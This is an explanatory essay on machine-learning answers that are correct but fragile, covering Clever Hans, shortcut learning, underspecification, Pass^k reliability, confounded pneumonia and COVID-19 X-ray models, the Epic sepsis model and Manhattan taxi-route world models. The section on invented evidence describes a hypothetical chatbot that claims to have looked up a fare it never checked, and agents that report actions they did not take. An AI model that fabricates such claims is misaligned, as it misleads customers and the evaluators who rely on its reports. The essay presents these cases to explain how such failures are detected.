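# Correct but fragile answers from AI systems, and how to detect them before they fail

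## What it means for a correct answer to be fragile

Developers judge AI systems mostly by how often they answer correctly on a test, usually a held-out test. They collect a set of cases, train the system on most of them and score it on the rest. Because all the cases come from the same source, a high score is good evidence of how the system will perform on further cases from that source, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on others. Cases in use can differ from those in the test if, for example, a hospital replaces its scanner or customers start phrasing their requests differently. This difference is called distribution shift.

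A correct answer is fragile when it depends on something that the test score does not show and that may be missing when the system is used. The answer may depend on a correlation that happens to hold in the test cases, or on evidence that the system invented and that happens to agree with the truth. It may also depend on the test being too weak to distinguish sound solutions from unsound ones, in which case an unsound solution passes until someone tests it more strictly.

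### Clever Hans

The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that a German named von Osten began to exhibit in 1904. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. When someone asked for three times four, he tapped twelve times, and he spelled words using a code of taps (Center for Inquiry, 2013). A commission that included two zoologists, a psychologist and a circus manager tested him that year and, according to FutureLearn, found no trickery.

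The commission was right about the trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation by keeping the questions the same and changing what the questioner knew. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse read number cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums knowing the answers.

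Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He was responding to posture. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch his foot, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up slightly and unintentionally, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for three plus four, held still until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps.

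An audience that only ever supplied questioners who knew the answer could have tested Hans for years and recorded scores above 90% throughout.

### Shortcuts

Machine learning's name for this, shortcut learning, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the training and test cases but is not the rule the task calls for. The paper's smallest demonstration is a neural network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke it, because the network had learned location and ignored shape.

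At least three rules fit those training pictures: sorting by the object's shape, by its location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The held-out pictures also fit all three, so no number of them could show which rule the network had learned. The network also could not have learned from its training data that people cared about shape. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set, such as ones with scrambled sizes or positions, can distinguish the rules.

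The same problem goes by several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study it under different labels and mostly cite their own members. They also explain that standard testing misses the problem because test sets often contain the same accidental correlation as the training data.

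*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes a case close to a modern Clever Hans. Jouaiti and Ma took recordings that researchers use to detect speech disorders, cut out the speech, and trained classifiers on the remaining silence. On TORGO, a collection of speakers with and without the motor speech disorder dysarthria, one of the three sets of audio features they tried gave an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings. TORGO has only 15 speakers and the test used about a fifth of them, so the difference between those scores is not meaningful. The high score on silence is still worrying, because silence can carry traces of the room and the microphone but hardly any of the disorder. The effect did not appear in a small collection of Parkinson's patients and healthy speakers, where the same features scored 0.46 on silence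 and 0.74 on the full recordings.

### Two hospitals

A shortcut can make a model more accurate in testing but less accurate in use. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease from X-rays. Each image contains a genuine sign of the disease, which agrees with the correct diagnosis in 85% of cases. It also contains an irrelevant cue, such as a mark from one particular machine, which agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases because of how this hospital assigns patients to machines. At a second hospital, which assigns patients differently, the cue agrees in only 50% of cases. The sign still agrees in 85% because it is biological.

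Compare a model that follows the cue with a model that follows the sign, on 1,000 cases at each site, and assume that the sign is equally accurate whether or not the cue is right:

| Correct answers | Home, cue agrees with diagnosis (950 cases) | Home, cue disagrees (50 cases) | Home, all 1,000 | New site, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the cue | 950 | 0 | 950 | 500 |
| Model that follows the sign | about 808 | about 42 | 850 | 850 |

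On the home test, the cue-follower scores ten points higher, so any sensible developer would choose it. At the new site, it does no better than chance. The ranking reverses wherever the cue's agreement drops below 85%.

The problem was already visible in the home data, in the 50 cases where cue and diagnosis disagree. The cue-follower gets all of them wrong, but 50 cases in 1,000 can lower a model's average accuracy by at most five points, and the cue-follower more than makes up for that on the other 950. Average accuracy weights each group of cases by its size. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) observes that this makes differences between groups less visible. The alternative is worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. On the home data, this is 0% for the cue-follower and about 85%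 for the sign-follower.

To compute it, somebody has to know about the cue and use it to label the cases. Delzer and Bender point out that such labels are rarely available. They also found that having so few of these minority cases made the choice between models unreliable. A test set of 100 images from the home hospital would contain about five of them.

At the hospital that supplied the data, a model that combined the cue and the sign would be no more accurate than one that used the cue alone. The two disagree in about 185 of the 1,000 cases, and the cue is right in about 77% of those. If ill and healthy patients are equally common and errors are equally likely in both groups, the best possible rule there is to follow the cue every time. The training procedure worked correctly, because it found the rule that scores highest on that hospital's data.

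### Equal scores, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls failures like the two-hospital one structural, meaning that a model must use the bad rule to get the best score on the home data. The paper focuses on a different problem, underspecification, which can arise even when a good rule would score just as well. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. If those models follow different rules, their held-out scores can't show which one to choose, and chance details of training determine which one is returned.

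An epidemic model can fit early case counts well and still be wrong about the peak. In the standard equations, early infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 10 infectious days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs that fit the early data but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

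D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They scored almost the same on the ordinary test, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

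Every copy scored lower on pixelated images, which is the familiar effect of distribution shift. Underspecification shows up in the spread between scores, which grew more than twentyfold among models that had scored nearly the same on the ordinary test. The ordinary scores did not predict which copies would cope better, although they were so close together that there was little to predict from. Similarly, ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, again identical except for random initialisation, varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test.

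D'Amour and colleagues call such evaluations stress tests and describe three designs, all of which apply to the two-hospital example. A stratified test scores subgroups separately, such as the 50 cases in which the cue misleads. A shifted test uses cases from a different source, such as the second hospital. A contrastive test edits a single case, such as by erasing the machine's mark from an X-ray, and checks whether the diagnosis changes when it should not. This test can be run without a second hospital, but only if someone already suspects that the mark affects the diagnosis.

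### Invented evidence and weak tests

A correlation is at least present in the input, whereas fabrication means citing evidence or data the system never had, or claiming actions it never carried out. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that it has looked up her fare and that she may bring one bag. It hasn't looked anything up, but the answer is correct because her fare, like most, includes one bag. A grader who checks only the answer will pass it. The chatbot will give the same assurance to a customer whose fare has a different allowance, and that answer will be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues mention an equivalent problem in image models, which can caption an image plausibly without using it.

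Fabrication matters more once systems act. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading their results until it stops. It can search a database, run code or issue a refund. The trace, or transcript, is the full record of a run, including the messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the trace from the outcome in its engineering guidance. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An evaluator can also use the trace to check whether the agent made a true statement without gathering any evidence for it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own exercises because average pass rates left out too much about how agents behave and fail.

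Checking the outcome is still not always enough, because the check can be too weak. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, scores an agent by comparing the final state of a shop's or airline's database with the correct final state, and by looking for required facts in the agent's replies. Yao, Shinn and colleagues concede that passing is "necessary but not sufficient" for a good run. For example, an agent might process a return without the explicit confirmation that the shop's rules require. The simulated customer wanted the return, so the database ends up correct. If a real customer were only asking about her options, the same agent would process a return she hadn't requested.

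Until Pfungst obtained large blinders, his test of whether Hans needed a visual signal was also weak. In 39 of 108 trials with small blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen past them. He was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly saw nothing. Von Osten counted both groups as trials without sight. By that count, Hans answered correctly more than half the time with his eyes covered, which seemed to prove that he needed no visual signal.

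Fragility is different from ordinary error. In the two-hospital example, the sign-follower gets 150 home cases wrong, and those mistakes lower its score immediately. It makes mistakes at about the same rate at the second hospital. The cue-follower's weakness is hidden among its correct answers, so it doesn't affect the score until the cue is gone.

Fragile success is not necessarily deception either, because deception requires an intention to mislead. Von Osten believed in his horse, and Pfungst attributed von Osten's demonstrations to autosuggestion. Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed, but fabrication depends only on whether the system had the evidence or took the action it claimed. A deceptive system could also produce correct answers on false grounds, but showing this would require evidence beyond the false statement itself.

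### Success once and success every time

Agents add one more way for a single score to mislead. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent can finish a task on Monday and fail the identical task on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, Pass^k: the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. For one task with success probability $p$, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sets out, it equals $p^k$. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time therefore has

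$$\text{Pass}^4 = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.4096,$$

or about 41%. The older measure with the confusingly similar name pass@k gives the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. For the same agent, pass@4 is 99.8%. It suits a programmer who can try four solutions and keep the one that works. Pass^k suits a business whose four customers each get one attempt.

An evaluator does not know $p$ and has to estimate $p^k$, the chance that $k$ runs all succeed. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. For $k = 4$, eight successes in ten runs give 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 41%, but this method overestimates on average when there are few runs. Both estimates also assume that no run changes the conditions for a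 later one, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states. If the first run cancels a booking, the evaluator must restore it before the second.

The 41% applies to a single task and does not carry over directly to an average across many. An agent that always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest also averages 80%, but its Pass^4 is 80% rather than 41%. Real agents fall in between. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, the best agent, running on the model Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.79% of attempts. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have succeeded three times out of three on about 40% of them. The actual figure was 58.82%, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. Results can still vary considerably between runs. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent that operates a computer through its screen completed about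 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so on roughly four tasks in ten, a single run could have either succeeded or failed.

Pass^k would not have shown that Hans was fragile, because it repeats a task under the same conditions. A horse that is right 98% of the time under his usual conditions has a Pass^4 of 92%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates consistency across repeated runs from robustness to changed conditions. It measures robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. By this measure, the cue-following hospital model scores 0.53 and the sign-following one scores 1, even if both give the same answer every time they see the same X-ray. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

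## Hospital models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran much the same comparison as the hypothetical two-hospital example, but with real X-rays. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept all the Indiana images for testing.

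They scored the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| AUC by training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
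|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored high on a pooled held-out test, at 0.931. But on Mount Sinai patients alone it was no better than the network trained only there (0.805 against 0.802), and on NIH patients alone it was slightly worse than the NIH network. The extra accuracy appears only when the test compares a patient at one hospital with a patient at the other, which doctors don't need to do.

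### Why the hospital predicts pneumonia

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Anyone who knows which hospital an X-ray came from therefore knows a lot about the likely diagnosis.

A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of roughly 0.86. At those rates, about 92% of the positive images in the pooled test come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH. The rule therefore ranks a random positive image above a random negative one about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time, both images come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. Zech and colleagues tested this rule on the actual images and got 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network scored on test images from its own hospital.

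Using the hospital to predict pneumonia is statistically sound as long as the patients come from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. Suppose a hazy patch on the lung multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. The patch raises the probability to about 84% for a patient at Mount Sinai but only about 11% for one at NIH, because pneumonia is more common at Mount Sinai to begin with. A network that gave both patients the same score would do worse on the pooled test. But in Indiana, the network hasn't learned the local rate, and an image's resemblance to Mount Sinai's doesn't make pneumonia more likely.

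A network can use differences between hospitals only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, since each hospital used its own style. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

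A model built and used at a single hospital could also learn a location instead of a disease. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without one error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one machine's files were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict it.

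All this makes the shortcut available but doesn't show that the pneumonia networks used it. To test this, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, it scored 0.860 on the pooled test and 0.650 in Indiana. With 9.9% and 0.1%, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Giving NIH the higher rate instead also raised the pooled score but not the Indiana score.

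This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the overall rate of pneumonia and the number of patients from each hospital stayed the same. I would put less weight on the apparent decline in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, because Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The experiment does show that the large gain on the pooled test did not carry over to Indiana.

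The difference between hospitals' pneumonia rates can't explain every drop in the table. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images couldn't have learned that difference, yet it fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai's own images to 0.717 on NIH's. It may have learned the difference between departments. But other differences could also explain the drop. Mount Sinai's patients were older, and many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labels were also looser, counting an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

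### COVID-19 models and perfect confounding

Images of infected patients were scarce early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so developers often took positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Every difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. These datasets had nothing like the 50 home cases in the two-hospital example, which could have exposed the model that relied on the cue. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, Joseph Janizek calls this worst-case confounding and says that techniques for correcting milder confounding don't work here because no case breaks the association.

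In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal publication 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to see what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from an online repository of images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The second came from one region of Spain and seemed cleaner, but its positive and negative images still came from separate collections made at different times.

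Models trained on either dataset reached an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, one group of models scored 0.76 and the other 0.70. Their margin above guessing fell by about half, from about 0.49 to between 0.20 and 0.26, though the Allen School describes this as accuracy itself falling by half. The researchers were surprised that training on the Spanish dataset did not prevent this drop.

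They looked for the cause in two ways. The first used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. These maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the pictures, the image edges and the diaphragm. The second used generative networks to redraw a negative X-ray until it resembled a positive one, and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

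A saliency map can only suggest which parts of an image matter, so DeGrave and colleagues edited some images directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimated probability of disease for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about even odds. The positive patient's estimate fell only from near certainty to about 99%, so the model was also using other features. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size nearly always had a much smaller effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the estimate. These tests used individual images and were not averaged over a test set, but they show that changing the marker changes the output, which a saliency map cannot show.

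The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was that their network was too complex, but simpler models showed the same drop. The second was that the two datasets defined a positive case differently. Images chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

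In their speech study, Jouaiti and Ma cite a more direct test by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in X-rays and found that some COVID-19 models classified the images just as well.

These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

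### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model daily to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

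Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

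Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843, so about one in eight of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. Even that proportion overstates the model's value, because clinicians were already treating most of the patients it caught. An alert might have helped only the 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one patient for every 38 hospitalisations with alerts.

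The first model probably relied in part on a shortcut, because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Patients with sepsis usually get antibiotics, so an order is a good clue, but doctors place it because they already suspect an infection. The patients for whom a warning would be useful don't have an order yet. Kamran and colleagues tested this by keeping only the scores from before treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

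Different definitions of sepsis also account for part of the gap. Epic identified its cases from billing codes, and hospitals bill differently. Michigan used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Dutta and colleagues note that Cull and colleagues got 0.83, the top of Epic's range, when they evaluated the same model at another hospital using diagnosis codes.

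Epic dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect modelled the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and the two sides disagreed about what to count.

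The effects of timing and the shortcut are hard to separate, because an antibiotic order can only raise the model's AUC if the evaluation counts predictions made after the order. The hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing all changed between Epic's AUC of 0.76 and Michigan's 0.63, so we can't say exactly how much each contributed to the drop. The hospital clearly matters too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old model at four health systems with a single definition of sepsis, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

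#### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. Across the same four systems and 227,091 encounters, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

That is a real improvement, and the new model seems to depend much less on doctors having already acted. Dutta and colleagues mostly agree. They studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, where clinicians could not see the scores. Under their main definition of sepsis, the AUC did not fall when they discarded scores from after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first lactate test, which doctors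 order when they suspect sepsis. Some of that fall may have occurred only because the remaining patients were sicker and harder to rank, since the precision measure rose at the same time.

The overall AUC of 0.89, like the result of the pooled pneumonia test, combines groups with very different rates of disease. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the rate was 10% and the AUC was 0.75. Ranking most admitted patients above most people who went home is easy, and it raises the overall AUC. Being ill enough for admission is medically relevant, so using it isn't a shortcut in the way that using a metal token is. But the AUC of 0.75 is the one that applies to a doctor using the model on a ward.

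False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at the four systems had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours. The right threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or be overwhelmed by alerts. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the new version, and more than 100 still used the old one.

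### Background noise in medical speech recordings

More recent work shows that medical datasets still have this problem. Jouaiti and Ma tested what classifiers could learn from the silence in five collections of speech recordings. One collection, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so there was no diagnosis to predict. They instead tested whether a classifier could tell where each recording was made, much as a model can identify the hospital from an X-ray. Using silence alone, it reached an F1 score of 0.89, slightly better than with the full recordings.

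NeuroVoz is perhaps more worrying, because everyone in it was recorded with the same equipment in the same conditions. It contains 54 people with Parkinson's disease and 58 without. Classifiers given only the silent parts of the recordings still scored between 0.65 and 0.71, close to the 0.69 to 0.75 they reached on full recordings. After noise-removal software was applied to the silent parts, the scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, where guessing would score about 0.5. The background noise apparently contained some information about the diagnosis, but its source is unknown. The test set had only about 22 speakers.

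In the depression collection, silence and full recordings gave similar scores, mostly between 0.66 and 0.75. But only 66 of the 275 people were depressed, so a classifier that called everyone healthy would score about 0.66. The classifier got little useful information from either kind of recording, so the similar scores aren't good evidence of a shortcut.

Jouaiti and Ma found the cue in the dysarthria recordings but could not remove it. The most influential features were related to loudness, which depends on the microphone and how far away the speaker sits. After they equalised the volume, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence.

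### What a second hospital can and can't show

Validating a model at an outside hospital, the usual advice after results like these, would have caught most of the failures above. A large drop in accuracy is a warning whatever its cause, since patients at the new hospital get the lower accuracy. But the drop doesn't identify the cause, because the labels may differ or the patients may be sicker. Performance can also drop within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 X-ray model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, gathered over an overlapping period that ended about eleven months later.

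The absence of a drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Zech and colleagues found no statistically significant drop when they tested either single-hospital network on images from Indiana, but only 39 of those images were positive, so they could easily have missed a real drop.

A model may also keep its accuracy at a second site because that site has the same artefact as the first. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' shoulders sat in different positions in the positive and negative images, and that the difference ran the same way in both datasets. A model that relied on shoulder position would keep that part of its accuracy on the outside test. The researchers also showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset. If men were more likely to be infected in both places, a model could use sex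 as a clue and appear to detect disease. Some of the 0.70 to 0.76 that the models scored on the outside test may therefore come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance reflected real signs of COVID-19.

Some artefacts exist at nearly every hospital because they come from medical practice. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. The tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It could then pass validation at many hospitals, because they all use chest tubes, and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet. The antibiotic orders in the first sepsis model are another artefact of this kind.

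In these cases, which patients a model is tested on matters more than which hospital they come from. Testing the lung model on patients without tubes, or the sepsis model on scores from before treatment, removes the suspected cue. Developers can also try to train a model to ignore a cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* did this with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and accuracy improved at an outside hospital. Both approaches require someone to have thought of the cue first.

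Local retraining makes this more urgent. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had tuned the new model to their own patients, so the results are weak evidence of how an untuned copy would perform. A hospital that tunes a model on its own records and then tests it on more of its own records is running another held-out test. At Mount Sinai, both brands of X-ray machine would have been in both sets, so such a test would not have exposed a model that relied on the difference between them.

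## A model of New York taxi routes that fails when drivers must detour

A complete map of a city shows every possible route, so researchers can use it to check a model of the city. X-ray models are harder to check because nobody can list everything in an X-ray that might correlate with a disease. Researchers who suspect that such a model relies on a shortcut have to guess what the shortcut is.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to give taxi directions in Manhattan. They then asked whether the networks had learned a world model, which here means an internal map consistent with the streets, covering which moves are possible at each intersection and where each leads. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers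 use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators.

### Nearly perfect directions

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of rides from New York taxi records and generated the routes themselves, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example lists the origin, the destination, the moves, such as north or southwest, and an end-of-ride marker. The models learned to predict the next item in these lists and never received the map.

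Each of the three models was trained on a different kind of route. Shortest paths are the most direct routes. Noisy shortest paths are the most direct routes after the length of each street is randomly changed to imitate traffic. Random walks wander through the streets and often loop around before they stop.

All three models did well on trips between pairs of points that were not in the training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, meaning every move followed a real street and the route ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Each model's first choice for the next move was legal nearly 100% of the time.

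### Whether the models tell places apart

A high score for legal moves is weaker evidence that a model has learned a map than it seems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full. Many intersections in Manhattan likewise allow the same moves, so a model that treats two of them as the same place may not make an illegal move until later in the ride.

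The paper therefore proposes two tests that use continuations several moves long. In both, a model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%.

The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should, because any continuation possible after one route is also possible after the other.

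The distinction test checks whether a model can tell different places apart. It compares two routes that lead to different situations, so that some continuations are possible after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of those continuations that the model correctly accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions between the two routes that are correct.

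| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A correct map would score 1.00 on every measure. The random-walk model is almost perfect at telling places apart but passes the compression test only half the time. The other two do badly on both tests, although all three score the same on legal moves. Large language models showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people but scored only 0.21 on compression.

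Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw each model's map from its routes. Their algorithm matched each move to a real street if it could, and added a false street only if it couldn't. The map for the random-walk model still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

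### What one detour does

To simulate detours around closed roads, the researchers overrode each model's moves with a fixed probability per move and let the model continue from wherever the forced move led. The substitute was either a randomly chosen legal move (a random detour) or the legal move to which the model assigned the lowest probability (an adversarial detour). A valid route to the destination always remained.

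| Share of valid rides, by chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random detours | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random detours | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial detours | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
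| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial detours | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, adversarial detours | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors are as large as 0.05, so small differences between cells mean little, but the fall from 0.99 to 0.69 is large. The shortest-path training routes average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of rides of that length have no detour. The model completed 69% of its rides, so it apparently failed on most rides with even one detour. This estimate is rough because rides vary in length, but the score of 0.08 at a 10% chance of detours also suggests that the model seldom recovered from detours.

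The model trained on shortest routes most likely fails after detours because those routes never contain a wrong turn. After a forced detour, the moves so far are usually no longer the start of any shortest route between the origin and destination, so nothing in the training data resembles them. Random walks contain many wrong turns, so a model trained on them has learned to continue from almost anywhere.

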